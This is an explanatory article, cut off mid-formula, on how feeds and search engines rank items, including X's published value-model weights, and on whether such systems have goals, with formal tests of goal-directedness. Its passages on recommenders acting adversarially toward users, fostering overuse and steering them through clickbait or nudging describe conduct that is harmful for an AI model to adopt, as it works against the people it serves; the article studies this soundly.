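# Do recommendation and search systems have goals, and how well do they perform?

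## How recommendation and search systems choose what to show

A ranking system is software that selects items from a large collection and puts them in order for one person. Recommender systems, such as those behind YouTube, Spotify and most social media feeds, rely mainly on a record of what people have watched, read or bought. Search engines respond to a query. A ranking system's operator is the organisation that builds, tunes and runs it.

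People often say that these systems "want" clicks or watch time. They may be referring to what engineers built the system for, the quantity its training maximises, what it does in practice, or what its operator intends. These can differ, and telling them apart requires some knowledge of how the system works.

Sun (2026), in *A Position Paper on Recommender Systems in the Era of Autonomous Agents*, describes a recommender as a system that takes three inputs at time *t* and returns a ranked list of items. The inputs are a user, the record of interactions between users and items up to *t*, and any conditions on which items are eligible. The rule that turns these inputs into a list is the system's policy, whether an engineer wrote it by hand or a computer fitted it to data.

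### Two requests

When someone opens a video app that holds a hundred million videos, running a large model on every video would take far too long, so the app narrows the collection in stages. Brown (2025), in *Recommended Selves*, describes four stages, following a description by Thorburn, Bengani and Stray. Moderation removes or flags material that breaks the platform's rules. Candidate generation then cuts what remains to about 500 items that might interest the viewer. Ranking scores each item, and re-ranking adjusts the list as a whole, for instance when one channel has taken all the top places.

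Candidate generation has to use little computation, and usually several methods run in parallel. One fetches new videos from channels the viewer follows, and another fetches whatever is popular in the viewer's country. A third uses embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a learned model assigns to each viewer and each video. The model places viewers close to the kind of video they have watched before, and the system retrieves the videos nearest to the viewer. The ranking stage can use a larger model because it handles only a few hundred videos. For each one, it estimates how likely the viewer is to finish it, like it, comment on it or dismiss it. These observable reactions are called engagement. The app shows the ranked list and logs what the viewer does, and the log becomes training data for the next version of the model.

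Suppose the same person types "bleed a radiator" into a search engine. By then, a crawler has already copied billions of pages, and an index lists, for each word, the pages that contain it. The engine corrects the query's spelling, adds synonyms and pulls candidate pages from the index, matching some by shared words and others by embeddings. A ranker then estimates each page's relevance from evidence such as where the query's words appear, which other sites link to the page, how old it is and what earlier searchers clicked. The ranker's training labels may come from clicks or from paid raters, who follow written guidelines to grade how well pages match queries. Final rules drop near-duplicates, demote spam, limit how many results one site can have and make room for maps and advertisements.

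Search engines and recommendation systems go through much the same stages to choose what to show. But a search engine has a query, which gives some indication of what the person wants and makes some pages plainly irrelevant, while a video app has to rely mostly on past behaviour.

### The value model

The ranking stage of a feed produces many predictions per item and needs a single number to sort by. The formula that combines them is the value model. In its usual form it multiplies the predicted probability *p* of each reaction by a weight *w* and adds the results:

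$$V = w_1 p_1 + w_2 p_2 + \dots + w_n p_n$$

This example uses three videos, three reactions and invented numbers. A like has a weight of 1, and a tap on "not interested" has a weight of −5. The weight on a comment starts at 1, and the operator then raises it to 5.

| Video | Like | Comment | "Not interested" | Score, comment weight 1 | Score, comment weight 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repair tutorial | 0.30 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.27 | 0.35 |
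| Football highlights | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| Political quarrel | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.50 |

The higher comment weight reverses the whole ranking, moving the tutorial from first to last and the quarrel from last to first, although the predictions, the videos and the viewer are the same. The change is abrupt, since the original order holds at any comment weight below 3 and is fully reversed by 3.4.

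Real value models have more terms, some of them unrelated to engagement. In a simplified example that Brown takes from Thorburn, Bengani and Stray, a like has a weight of 1, a comment 3, a share 10 and expected viewing time 4. The model then subtracts 6 times the probability that the account is fake, 7 times the probability that the item is low-quality news and 10 times the probability that it is clickbait.

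An objective function is a quantity that training or ranking is set up to maximise, and a feed of this type has two. Engineers train the predictor to make accurate forecasts, including forecasts that nobody will react. If it is accurate, about a tenth of the posts it gives a 10% chance of a comment will get one. The second objective is the value model, a formula whose weights people chose, which the system uses to sort posts after the predictor has made its forecasts. It is therefore imprecise to say that the neural network "is trained to maximise engagement", since the maximising happens in the sorting step.

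Both objectives rely on proxies, measurable quantities that stand in for what someone wants. Sun points out that interaction data show what a person interacted with but not why. For example, a comment gets the same weight whether it expresses delight or fury.

### The published code of Twitter and X

Operators rarely disclose their value models. The main exception is Twitter, which released much of its recommendation code in 2023, shortly before it became X. *Twitter's Recommendation Algorithm*, a web page that collects early reactions to the release, describes the usual pipeline of candidate sourcing, ranking by a machine-learning model, and final rules that removed posts from blocked accounts and posts the user had already seen. *What can we learn from Twitter's open source algorithm*, from NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics, notes that the code itself lacked key parameters and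 that the most useful information came from a readme file spotted by Jeff Allen, a former Facebook data scientist.

That file held the value model. In the list that the vendor blog PostEverywhere reproduces from it, a like has a weight of 0.5, a repost 1, a reply 13.5, and a reply that the post's author then engages with 75. Negative feedback has a weight of −74 and a report −369. Other accounts of the same release give different weights. NYU's Center put a reply at 27 times a repost, possibly because it read an earlier version. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* noted that Twitter had already updated the file once since publishing it. The page of early reactions also includes a claim that likes got a boost of 30 and replies only 1, which would make likes count for more than replies. Those figures probably belong to a different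 ranker. X's *the algorithm*, the repository's own description, shows that the notification service alone has two rankers, a light one that narrows the candidates and a heavy one that makes the detailed predictions.

X released a new code base in January 2026. heise online's *X Releases Timeline Algorithm* reports that it included the architecture but not the weights or training data, so readers could learn that a block counts against a post but not by how much. Researchers quoted in Engadget's *X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say* (2026) thought the release was of little use for understanding the platform. X published the weights in a much larger release on 13 August 2026. Antipov (2026), in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* ("Copying a link is worth 40 times a like"), says that this release also included the filtering code.

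The most detailed walkthrough of that release is a blog post, *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, whose author traced the code with AI help. For each request, the system gathers a few thousand posts, and a ranking model called Phoenix makes about 60 predictions for each post. The value model multiplies each prediction by a fixed weight and adds up the results. The system keeps 50 posts and shows the user 35, with the extras covering any that later visibility checks remove.

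In this release, a report has a weight of −234 and a like has a weight of 0.5. Each weight multiplies the predicted probability that this particular viewer will report or like the post, and the formula doesn't count reports already made. This is why, as the blog post explains, the rumour that one report cancels 468 likes is wrong. Rare reactions need large weights to have much effect on the score. For example, a 0.1% predicted chance of a report subtracts 0.234 points, as much as a 46.8% predicted chance of a like would add.

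The system then adjusts the summed scores. A second post by the same author keeps 62.5% of its score, a third 43.75%, and so on down to a floor of 25%. Posts from accounts the viewer does not follow keep 75%, so one that scores 1.0 ranks below a followed account's original post at 0.8. Another step balances score against variety by moving down posts that closely resemble others in the list. Some preferences are built into the weights themselves. For example, when two users follow each other, the weight on a reply to an original post rises from 5 to 20.

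Later releases changed the weights again. The most recent analysis is *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, a thread from late November or early December 2026 by Mick, an X user who goes through each release with the chatbot Claude. Its figures have not been independently checked.

| Predicted reaction | 2023 | August 2026 | Late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.708 |
| Copying the link | not listed | 20 | 20 |
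| "Not interested" (2023: negative feedback) | −74 | −43.2 | −55.72 |
| Report | −369 | −234 | −234 |

Mick stresses that the penalty for "not interested" has grown since August, but the weight on a like has grown faster, so the penalty is now about 79 times the weight on a like, down from 86. The ratios between weights matter because multiplying every weight by the same number would leave the sorted order unchanged. Even the ratios are hard to compare across years, since the weights multiply predictions from different models.

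The same thread describes a new label for posts that fish for replies. According to X's documentation, the system will not count predicted replies for a post with this label, but the public code lacks the final switch that would activate this. *X opens algorithm to public that determines how posts are ranked, filtered*, by Kumari, cites TechCrunch as reporting that X also withheld the systems that use its language model Grok to predict whether a post breaks the rules, to avoid helping spammers. An anonymous guide to the August code, *What's missing* (2026), lists the trained parameters of the live Phoenix model and the advertising auction as also missing. An outsider can therefore compute how X would combine a given set of predictions, but cannot compute the predictions themselves, and so cannot reproduce anyone's feed.

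### Prediction, exploration and long horizons

The scorer that X published uses the simplest of three designs. It predicts the viewer's reactions to each post and ranks posts by the weighted sum of those predictions. The score includes only immediate reactions, not any effect a post might have on the viewer's behaviour next week.

A system that chooses posts only by predicted response learns only about the posts it shows. If it underrates new posts, they stay at the bottom, and it gets no data to correct the mistake. A bandit algorithm addresses this by sometimes choosing an option because its value is uncertain. Suppose an established post has 40 likes from 1,000 viewings and a new one has none from 5. The first has a like rate close to 4%. The second looks worse, but after only five viewings its true rate could still plausibly be 20%. One common method, Thompson sampling, draws a random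 rate for each post from those plausible given its record, then shows the post with the higher draw. If the system began by treating all rates as equally likely, it would show the new post about 78% of the time. That share would shrink if further viewings brought few likes.

According to *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, X's August code contained such a bandit for posts with little exposure, but it was switched off by default. A simpler rule, which was on, could lift one post by a little-known author to around fifteenth place.

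Reinforcement learning extends the horizon. The system treats its dealings with a user as a sequence in which each choice affects the situation it will face next, and training maximises the total reward over the sequence:

$$r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots$$

Here *r* is the reward at each step, such as minutes watched, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that discounts later rewards. One video might hold a viewer for ten minutes tonight but make him quit the app permanently. Another might hold him for six minutes tonight and bring him back for six minutes every night after that. A system that sorts by tonight's minutes would show the first. With γ at 0.9, the discounted total is 10 for the first video and 6 ÷ (1 − 0.9) = 60 for the second, so a reinforcement learner that had estimated these effects correctly would show the second.

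The case for saying that these systems have goals depends on their design. A predict-and-sort system pursues engagement, if at all, only in the sorting step and only for the current list. A bandit algorithm gives up some expected reward now for information that increases reward later. This is at least a simple form of using means to an end, though the standard version assumes that the algorithm's choices don't change users. Reinforcement learning can favour an action solely for its later effects, which may include effects on the user.

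The distinction between one-step and long-horizon systems is less clear in practice. An operator can train an ordinary predictor to forecast whether the user will come back tomorrow and give that forecast a weight in the ranking. It can also keep a one-step ranker and adjust the weights every few months according to which version retained more users, in which case the long-term optimization happens in the tuning rather than in the ranker.

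### Large generative models

The models that make the predictions have changed a good deal since 2023. PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* (2026) reports that X's January 2026 system replaced features designed by engineers with a transformer, the type of neural network behind chatbots, adapted from the Grok-1 language model. The transformer uses a user's past actions to estimate what the user will do with each candidate. In May 2026 X added a version that outsiders can run, which xAI's *x algorithm* (2026) describes as a single script that goes from retrieval to ranking. The model in this version has only two layers, according to the newsletter Machine Learning At Scale, which estimates, but could not verify, that the production model is at least ten times larger on every dimension.

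Phoenix is less like a chatbot than its architecture might suggest. It outputs probabilities of likes, replies and blocks, which the value model still combines using weights that people set. Phoenix also scores each post independently of the other candidates. The change of architecture alone does not make the system optimise over a longer period or change what it maximises. Language models are used more directly in labelling, where, according to Mick, a Grok-based check labels posts that fish for replies.

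Other designs merge the stages. In OneRec, which the Chinese video company Kuaishou introduced in 2025, a single model generates identifiers of videos to show, much as a language model generates words. Further training steers its output towards lists that a reward model scores highly. This bears on the question of goals because training builds the preference for one reaction over another into the network, whereas X's code stores it as a list of numbers that anyone can read and edit.

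### What might have the goal

The claim that a feed has watch time as its goal could be about at least three things. One is the deployed policy, the fixed mapping from user and history to list that is running at a given moment. For X, this is the current Phoenix network, the weights and the rules. Any goal the policy has must show in how it chooses what to list.

The system can also be defined as the policy together with its retraining. Each version of the model learns from people's reactions to lists that an earlier version chose. Over months, this could shift the lists towards material that produces more of the measured reaction, even if no single version computes anything beyond the next list.

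The remaining candidate for having goals is the operator, whose staff choose the proxies, set the weights and replace versions they dislike. When users learned to write posts just to get replies, the published value model kept giving points for predicted replies, as its formula required. People at X decided that those replies should not count and wrote the label.

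## What it takes to have a goal

Philosophers and engineers disagree about what having a goal requires. On some accounts a thermostat has a goal, while on others very few feeds do. The choice of account determines whether a feed's goal belongs to the policy, to the policy together with its retraining, or to the operator.

Five simple systems help show where the accounts differ. A thermostat switches a boiler on when a room is too cold and off when it is warm enough. A chronological feed lists posts from followed accounts, newest first. A keyword search formula scores each page by how often the query's words occur in it, with extra weight for rare words. A next-click predictor shows the items it predicts the user is most likely to click. A long-horizon recommender has learned by reinforcement learning to maximise total watch time over many visits.

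### Feedback from a goal

An account from early work on control systems defines purpose without referring to minds. Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow (1943), in *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*, call behaviour purposeful if it may be interpreted as directed at a final condition, in which the object reaches a definite relation in space or time to something else. They admit that "may be interpreted" is vague, and they rely largely on examples to clarify the definition. A clock and a gun can both serve a purpose, but the clock's movement does not tend towards any final condition, and hitting something is not intrinsic to how a gun works. A target-seeking torpedo is different because signals from the target steer it.

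The torpedo relies on negative feedback, meaning that its remaining distance from the goal controls what it does next. Rosenblueth and colleagues hold that all purposeful behaviour requires signals from the goal at some point. Positive feedback, as in an amplifier that returns part of its output to its input, does not count because it adds to a signal without correcting it. They also distinguish predictive behaviour, such as a cat running to where the mouse is going to be, from non-predictive behaviour, such as an amoeba following whatever it is reacting to.

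This account works best when a goal has a definite end and therefore a definite error, as "keep the room at 20 degrees" does. "Get as much watch time as possible" has neither, because no amount of watch time would meet that goal.

### The intentional stance

Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, begins with three ways people predict what an object will do. People who take the physical stance use the object's material make-up and the laws of physics. Those who take the design stance assume it will work as designed, which is how anyone can tell when an alarm clock will ring. Those who take the intentional stance treat it as a rational agent. They work out what it ought to believe and desire, given its situation and purpose, then expect it to act to further those desires in light of those beliefs.

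Dennett holds that a system has beliefs and desires if we can predict its behaviour "reliably and voluminously" by assuming that it has them and acts rationally on them. In his view, there is no further question of whether it really has them.

Not everything has a goal on Dennett's account. He excludes a lectern, for example, because treating it as having beliefs and desires doesn't help us predict anything we couldn't already predict. We could say that the lectern believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants to stay there, but we already knew it would do nothing and invented the desire to fit.

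He does include the thermostat, as the most minimal case. But its states are barely about temperature, since the same mechanism could regulate the water in a tank or the speed of a train if attached to other equipment. If it had several ways of sensing cold and several ways of responding, such as buying fuel and checking for draughts, it would be much harder to reuse for anything else, and its beliefs would be more definitely about the room.

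An engineer can predict a thermostat perfectly well without mentioning desires, so its goal may seem to exist only for people who don't understand the wiring. Dennett replies by imagining Martians who can predict a stockbroker's every finger movement from physics. They would still miss a real pattern if they didn't see that countless other movements would have placed the same order. Whether the stance works is a matter of fact, even though observers choose whether to adopt it.

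*Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* adds a stricter requirement, the unity condition. An animal seeks food in many ways, in response to many sensory inputs, and no single chemical explanation covers just those behaviours. The goal unites them. A thermostat fails this condition because one simple mechanism explains every time it closes the switch.

### Beliefs, desires and consequences

A more demanding view requires the system to have beliefs and desires inside it. One internal state must represent how things are, another must represent an outcome to bring about, and the two must jointly cause the action. Dennett compares having a belief, on the realist version of this view, to having a virus. A person either has it or doesn't, and examining the brain could in principle settle which. In software, an examiner would look for a forecast of each action's results and a separate valuation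 of those results.

Another approach is to consider how the system learned. Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, argues that systems trained by reinforcement learning are agents, unlike those trained by supervised learning, in which a model is adjusted until its outputs match labelled examples. Both kinds of system satisfy the philosopher Fred Dretske's criteria, since both learn to produce particular outputs in response to particular inputs. But only reinforcement learning is sensitive to what an output helps to bring about, which is its instrumental value. Systems trained this way exploit the effects of their outputs on their later inputs.

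Judging whether a system is an agent by how it was trained gives a clear answer for most recommenders, but it can awkwardly separate systems that users couldn't tell apart. A ranker that sorts by an ordinary forecast of whether the user will return tomorrow might produce the same lists as a reinforcement learner, yet only the reinforcement learner would count as an agent.

### The argument from expected utility

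The best-known case for treating recommenders as agents comes from Burr, Cristianini and Ladyman (2018), in *An Analysis of the Interaction Between Intelligent Software Agents and Human Users*. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. An intelligent software agent is any program that one can describe as having a model of its environment, using the model to act towards its goals, and gathering information to update the model.
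2. A recommender has a set of possible actions, such as the videos it could show, and a model of how the user is likely to respond to each.
3. It has a utility function, which puts a number on each outcome, and the number depends on what the user does.
4. It chooses the action with the highest expected utility.
5. So a recommender is an agent whose reward depends on the user's actions, and it benefits from steering them.

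The formula behind the fourth premise is

$$EU(a, s_i) = \sum_{j=1}^{n} P(s_j \mid a, s_i)\, U(a, s_j)$$

Here *a* is an action, *s<sub>i</sub>* is the current state of the environment, and each *s<sub>j</sub>* is a state that might follow. *P* is the probability that *s<sub>j</sub>* follows if the agent takes the action, and *U* is the utility of *s<sub>j</sub>*. The agent computes the sum for every action and takes the one with the largest total.

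The running example is the click-through rate, the probability that a user clicks. If a click has a utility of 1 and anything else has a utility of 0, a video with an 8% chance of a click has an expected utility of 0.08, so the best action is to show the video most likely to be clicked. In an advertising auction, the utility of a click varies with the advertiser's bid. A bid of $2 per click on an advert with a 1% chance of a click is worth an expected 2 cents, so it loses to a 50-cent bid on an advert with a 6% chance, which is worth 3 cents.

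The value model of a feed like X's has the same form, with its predictions as the probabilities and its weights as the utilities. Reactions are not exclusive outcomes, since a user can both like and repost a post, but the two formulas agree as long as the utility of several reactions is the sum of their weights.

The first premise is easy to satisfy, since one can describe almost any program this way. It does not include Dennett's requirement that the description improve prediction. The part about updating also affects what counts as the agent. A fixed policy may take in new facts about a user, but it does not revise its model, so the policy together with its retraining fits the definition best.

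The second premise is true of any system that predicts how users will react, but not of the chronological feed or the keyword formula, which have no model of what the user will do.

The third premise is harder to assess. Burr and colleagues say that the designer selects a fixed utility function, which reflects the developer's goals. Some philosophers conclude that a machine's goals are really its makers' goals. It is also unclear which utility function a given system has. Burr and colleagues note that a recommender can be described as maximising either relevance for the user or clicks, and that technical papers often conflate the two. They are different because users click on clickbait and are then disappointed by it. Unlike most such systems, a search engine succeeds when the user finds the right link and leaves.

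The fourth premise needs the most care, because any procedure that sorts a list maximises something. A chronological feed maximises expected utility if utility means recency, and a falling stone does if utility means being lower. The premise excludes such cases only if *P* must be a forecast of what will follow the action. Unlike a timestamp, the next-click predictor's output meets this requirement, because it estimates the chance of a click if the system shows the item.

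Burr and colleagues concede that real systems often rely on heuristics, and they see no general reason to expect an artificial agent to compute outcomes and rewards. Some learning methods, for example, estimate the reward of an action directly, without listing its possible outcomes. The fourth premise describes the behavior of such systems but may not reflect how they work internally.

The conclusion is also weaker than the word "steering" suggests, because steering can benefit the user. Burr and colleagues distinguish coercion, such as an advert the user can't skip, from deception, such as clickbait, and from persuasion. Persuasion includes nudging, which exploits a user's biases, and trading, in which both sides gain, as when a site offers someone a good article in exchange for a click. If the system's and the user's utility functions match, the relationship is cooperative.

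### Is the likeliest click an end?

A next-click predictor forecasts the effect of showing an item and uses the forecast to select what to show. If the forecasts change, it shows something else. This is fairly close to choosing a means because it leads to an end.

However, the neural network only predicts how likely a person is to click each item, and a separate line of code sorts the items by that prediction. If an engineer reversed the sort, the same network would help show people the items they were least likely to click. Any preference for clicks therefore belongs to the network and the sorting step together.

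The system is also poor at increasing a user's total clicks. Suppose a woman reads the local weather page every morning. She has a 90% chance of clicking the page if the system recommends it, but she would have found it anyway. She has a 20% chance of clicking a certain video if the system recommends it, and no chance of finding it otherwise. Recommending the weather page adds nothing to her total clicks, while recommending the video adds 0.2 on average. The next-click predictor still recommends the weather page, because she is more likely to click it. It would also never recommend something that loses a click now but leads to three tomorrow.

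So we can say at most that the system selects items to get a click on the current list. That is enough for the fourth premise, but people usually mean much more when they say an app wants their attention.

### Agency by degrees

Some authors think a yes-or-no answer leaves out too much. *Agency in Humans and AI* (2026), a working paper from the University of Michigan, suggests no longer looking for one canonical definition and instead treating agency as having several dimensions, each more or less developed. In *Understanding Artificial Agency*, Dung uses five dimensions: goal-directedness, autonomy, and the abilities to affect the world directly, plan over the long term and act for reasons.

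In *Risks Deriving from the Agential Profiles of Modern AI Systems*, Crook applies eight dimensions to a recommender, a deep neural network that chooses videos on a platform like YouTube and was trained by reinforcement learning to maximise watch time.

| Dimension | Meaning | Crook's rating |
|---|---|---|
| Goal-directedness | Reliably brings about particular states of affairs in varied contexts | High |
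| Structural coherence | Has parts that cooperate | High |
| Learning | Changes its behaviour with experience | Fairly high |
| Flexibility | Adapts its behaviour to context | Moderate to high |
| Autonomy | Starts actions without outside prompting | Low to moderate |
| Temporal coherence | Coordinates earlier and later actions | Low to moderate |
| Reflexivity | Reflects on its preferences, goals and reasons | Very low |
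| Embodiment | Has a physical body in an environment | Very low |

The system has limited autonomy because, although it runs without supervision, it acts only when a user opens the app. It has some temporal coherence because it can work out a sequence of recommendations, but Crook says it lacks the kind of memory that would give it an identity over time. He finds no mechanism in current recommenders for reflexivity, the ability to contemplate their own goals.

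These are rough judgements, and Crook presents his chart of them as purely illustrative. The high score for goal-directedness is the least secure. He defines goal-directedness by what a system reliably brings about, but his evidence for the score is that engineers trained the system to maximise a specific quantity. A badly trained recommender would have the same objective and might bring about very little. Formal measures of goal-directedness are attempts to settle such questions from a system's behaviour.

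The profile also depends on the system's design. X's system would presumably score lower on structural coherence, because people set the weights separately from the network's training, and lower on temporal coherence, because it ranks only for the next list.

### Adversarial systems and addiction

Crook uses these profiles to explain how recommenders might harm people. People detect agents largely by their bodies, self-propelled movement and persistence over time. A runner who meets a growling dog, for example, slows down or changes route. A recommender has few of these signs, so people may not be on their guard, even though its learning and flexibility can make it hard to deal with.

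The danger arises if the system is adversarial. Crook defines system A as adversarial towards B if A behaves as if it were maximising a measure whose value depends on B acting against B's higher-order goals. These are goals a person has chosen on reflection and has to pursue over time, such as health or a career. An action goes against such a goal if it makes success less likely than a reasonable alternative would. If a student has a 70% chance of passing an exam after a night's sleep and a 50% chance after watching videos until 3 a.m., watching the videos goes against her goal. The words "as if" mean that the system can be adversarial without knowing what she wants or intending to harm her.

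He then sets four conditions that must hold before a system's profile helps to explain a harm, and applies them to digital addiction.

1. The user suffers harm from acting against higher-order goals while using the system. Crook cites research in which many people say they spend longer on these platforms than they would like, and a correlation between excessive use and poor mental health.
2. The system is adversarial in the sense above. Platforms that live on advertising need attention, and their recommenders behave as though they were maximising something close to time spent.
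3. The harm depends on the system's agent-like properties. He cites one study that linked recommender systems to excessive use of video sites and another that linked personalisation to addictive use of social media.
4. The harm depends on the user's failure to recognise the system as an agent.

Crook calls the fourth condition the most contentious. He accepts that his evidence for it is "merely suggestive": people respond differently to a system when researchers describe it in different terms. To test the condition properly, a study would have to make users see a recommender as an agent and then check whether they became more careful. If they did, he thinks the law could require platforms to display a notice.

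The second condition also looks weaker than he allows. Watch time counts an hour that a viewer regrets the same as an hour she is glad of, so the measure does not depend on regret as such. If including some regrettable hours were enough to make it depend partly on regret, a novelist paid by the page for a gripping book would be adversarial too. The condition is more convincing for users whose extra time comes mostly from overuse.

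### The five cases compared

The table applies each account to the five systems. Dennett discusses the thermostat, and the last two rows follow Butlin on learning and Crook on degrees where these apply. The other verdicts apply the accounts' conditions to cases that the original works do not discuss.

| System | Negative feedback | Intentional stance | Represented beliefs and desires | Learned from consequences | Degree of agency |
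|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | Yes | Barely | No | No | Very low |
| Chronological feed | No | No | No | No | Almost none |
| Keyword formula | No | No | No | No | Very low |
| Next-click predictor | Only in retraining, towards accurate forecasts | Yes, for a click on this list | In a thin sense | No | Moderate |
| Long-horizon recommender | Partly, as it has no fixed end | Yes, for total watch time | Only if it has separate forecasts and values | Yes | High on goal-directedness, low on reflexivity and embodiment |

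The chronological feed is the clearest example of a system that doesn't qualify as having a goal, and it closely resembles the lectern. Anyone who knows the feed's rule can predict the list, so it doesn't help to add that the feed wants people to see the latest news. Users can change what it shows them only by following or unfollowing accounts.

The intentional stance gives wrong predictions for the keyword formula. If the formula wanted to find helpful pages about bleeding a radiator, it would rank a good guide to "venting a heater" highly and ignore a page that repeats "bleed radiator" two hundred times. It does the reverse, which is easy to predict from the design stance. As with the gun, correction comes from the person, who sees poor results and rephrases the query.

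On the negative-feedback account of goals, a retrained next-click predictor has the goal of accuracy, not more clicks. The predictor uses a viewer's history only as evidence for its next forecast. If she ignores three football clips, she will probably get something else next, but the predictor responds to a run of clicks by the same process. A thermostat, by contrast, stops heating once the room is warm. Retraining corrects errors in the forecasts, and a click that was forecast as unlikely counts as an error just as much as a missing click that was forecast as likely. The loop that corrects towards more clicks runs through the operator, who replaces versions that get too few.

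Burr and colleagues also point out that watching one recommended video may increase the desire to watch another. This is positive feedback, so a spiral of viewing is not in itself purposeful by the 1943 definition, even if it serves the platform well. Their example of negative feedback is a search engine that answers the query and so ends the interaction.

The intentional stance works better for the predictor. Without knowing the network's parameters, an outsider can guess that someone who clicks on chess puzzles will also get chess interviews and chess jokes. The stance fails if the outsider attributes a longer-term goal to the predictor and expects it to give up a click tonight for a benefit next week. That expectation may be right for the long-horizon recommender, which is a practical difference between the two systems. A defender of the unity condition could still object that "it shows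 the item with the highest forecast" describes everything the predictor does, so talk of goals adds nothing.

If having a goal requires represented beliefs and desires, X's feed comes closer to qualifying than many long-horizon systems, even though it optimizes only the next list of posts. Many reinforcement learners store a single estimate of how good each action is, which merges what will happen with how much it matters. X's feed keeps these separate, with a network that predicts what users will do and a list of weights that sets how much each action counts. Its engineers can therefore change what it favours overnight without retraining the network. But it would have beliefs and desires only in a thin sense, because a weight of 20 on copying a link is just a number in a sum, and the system has no other representation of what copying a link is.

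### Recommenders that plan

Researchers have also begun to build recommenders around large language models that plan and use tools. *Autonomous Information Seeking* (Lin, Deldjoo and colleagues, 2026) describes a shift from "models that rank" to "systems that pursue goals". The agents it describes interpret a request in ordinary language, split it into smaller tasks, call tools such as search engines or rankers, track their progress and revise their suggestions. The paper's scale of autonomy starts with passive rankers at level 0 and includes systems that call tools at level 3, single planning agents at level 4, groups of agents at level 5 and a hypothetical society of agents at level 6.

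Lin and colleagues counted about 30 papers on such systems in 2024 and more than 90 in 2025. These figures measure research interest, not public use. They also stress that the final output of many of these systems is still a ranked list.

In *The Future is Agentic*, Yousefi Maragheh and Deldjoo (2025) give the example of a parent who asks a system for a Mickey Mouse birthday party. The system asks about colours and diets, and the parent replies that the food must be gluten-free. Separate agents then look for cakes, decorations and party favours, and another checks that everything fits the theme and the constraints. When the parent asks for a larger cake and some balloons, the system remembers the earlier answers and revises the plan.

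This changes the answer under several accounts of goals. There is now a definite end, and the checking step provides negative feedback within a single task by comparing the proposed party with the request and sending back whatever doesn't fit. The system also stores a description of the requested outcome separately from what it has found in the catalogue, and uses both to choose its next step. There is therefore a much stronger case that it represents beliefs and desires than there is for a list of weights. The intentional stance is also more useful here, because an observer can use it to predict that the system will reject a cake made with wheat flour and will ask about allergies if nobody has mentioned them.

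On Crook's dimensions, such a system would gain most in temporal coherence, because it has memory. It would gain somewhat in autonomy, because it can ask questions of its own, though a user still has to start the interaction. It would gain little in reflexivity, since checking a plan against a goal is different from asking whether the goal is worth having. Whether it meets Butlin's criterion depends on how the operator builds it. An operator can prompt an existing language model, without any training on the consequences of its recommendations, or can add reinforcement learning that rewards successful plans.

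The agent also represents a different goal, since the goal comes from the user's request and not from a record of clicks. Sun describes this as a move from objectives that a system infers from behaviour to explicit tasks whose completion someone can verify. Both kinds of goal may coexist. If the agent that looks for cakes calls an ordinary ranker, the user's request determines which cakes are acceptable, but predicted clicks or sales may still determine which comes first.

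Planning does not always improve the recommendations, either. In a pilot study on Amazon shopping data, Yousefi Maragheh and Deldjoo had systems rank the products a customer might choose next. They gave the same histories and candidate products to a single language model call and to several multi-agent designs. For representative samples of customers, no multi-agent design beat the single call on one measure without doing worse on another. The extra steps helped mainly with customers whose past purchases were unusually varied, and the researchers suggest using those steps only for such customers.

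## Tests for whether a system is pursuing a goal

Crook rated a recommender highly for goal-directedness because of how engineers had trained it. Formal tests are instead based on what a system does, or would do if circumstances changed.

### Agent or device

*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) turns Dennett's intentional stance into a calculation that compares two kinds of explanation for a system's recorded inputs and outputs. The system is explained either as a device, which follows a rule that maps what it senses to what it does, or as an agent, which has a goal and usually takes the best available action towards it.

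The observer lists the possible device rules and the possible goals, and gives each a weight for how plausible it is beforehand. Each rule or goal assigns some probability to the observed behaviour. *M<sub>d</sub>* is the weighted average of these probabilities over the rules, and *M<sub>g</sub>* is the weighted average over the goals. If the observer starts out thinking that agent and device are equally likely, Bayes' rule gives

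$$P(\text{agent} \mid \text{behaviour}) = \frac{M_g}{M_d + M_g}$$

Orseau and colleagues tried this on a triangle moving around a small grid with walls and four coloured balloons. The device rules could use only the triangle's last move and the contents of the cell in front of it. The possible goals were the four balloons. When the triangle ran in circles for 25 steps, the device explanation was hundreds of millions of times more likely. When it went straight to the magenta balloon, the agent explanation was about 940 times more likely. The agent explanation also won when the triangle took 66 steps to reach the blue balloon and 36 would have been enough, so a system can be inefficient and still count as an agent.

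The result depends on which explanations the observer allows. In one run, the triangle headed for one balloon and then turned towards another. The device explanation fitted better if agents had to keep a single goal throughout, but the agent explanation fitted much better once the observer allowed agents to switch goals occasionally.

The same calculation works for a feed. Suppose an observer thinks the feed is either a device that puts the newer of two posts first or an agent that puts the post more likely to be clicked first, and assumes that either would err 10% of the time. In 20 choices, the feed puts the post more likely to be clicked first 18 times and the newer post first 10 times. The agent explanation is then 9<sup>8</sup>, or about 43 million, times more likely.

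A system can qualify as an agent without planning. Orseau and colleagues give the example of the network in AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, that picks moves without searching ahead. Describing this network mechanically takes an enormous list of numbers, while "it wants to win at Go" is short and predicts a great deal. "It shows the item most likely to be clicked" has the same advantage over a list of a ranking network's parameters.

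### How well a goal predicts choices

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) scores how goal-directed a system is, rather than classifying it as an agent or a device. The score, called maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), is how much better the system's behaviour can be predicted by assuming it is optimising a given utility function than by guessing at random.

The analyst first chooses a decision, such as which video to show, and a utility function, such as 1 for a click and 0 otherwise. The next step is to work out how a system with that goal would behave at every level of skill. For each level of average utility, MacDermott and colleagues take the most random policy that achieves it, so that the model assumes nothing about the system beyond how well it does. When there is a single decision, these policies have the form

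$$\pi_\beta(d \mid s) = \frac{e^{\beta\, \mathbb{E}[U \mid d, s]}}{\sum_{d'} e^{\beta\, \mathbb{E}[U \mid d', s]}}$$

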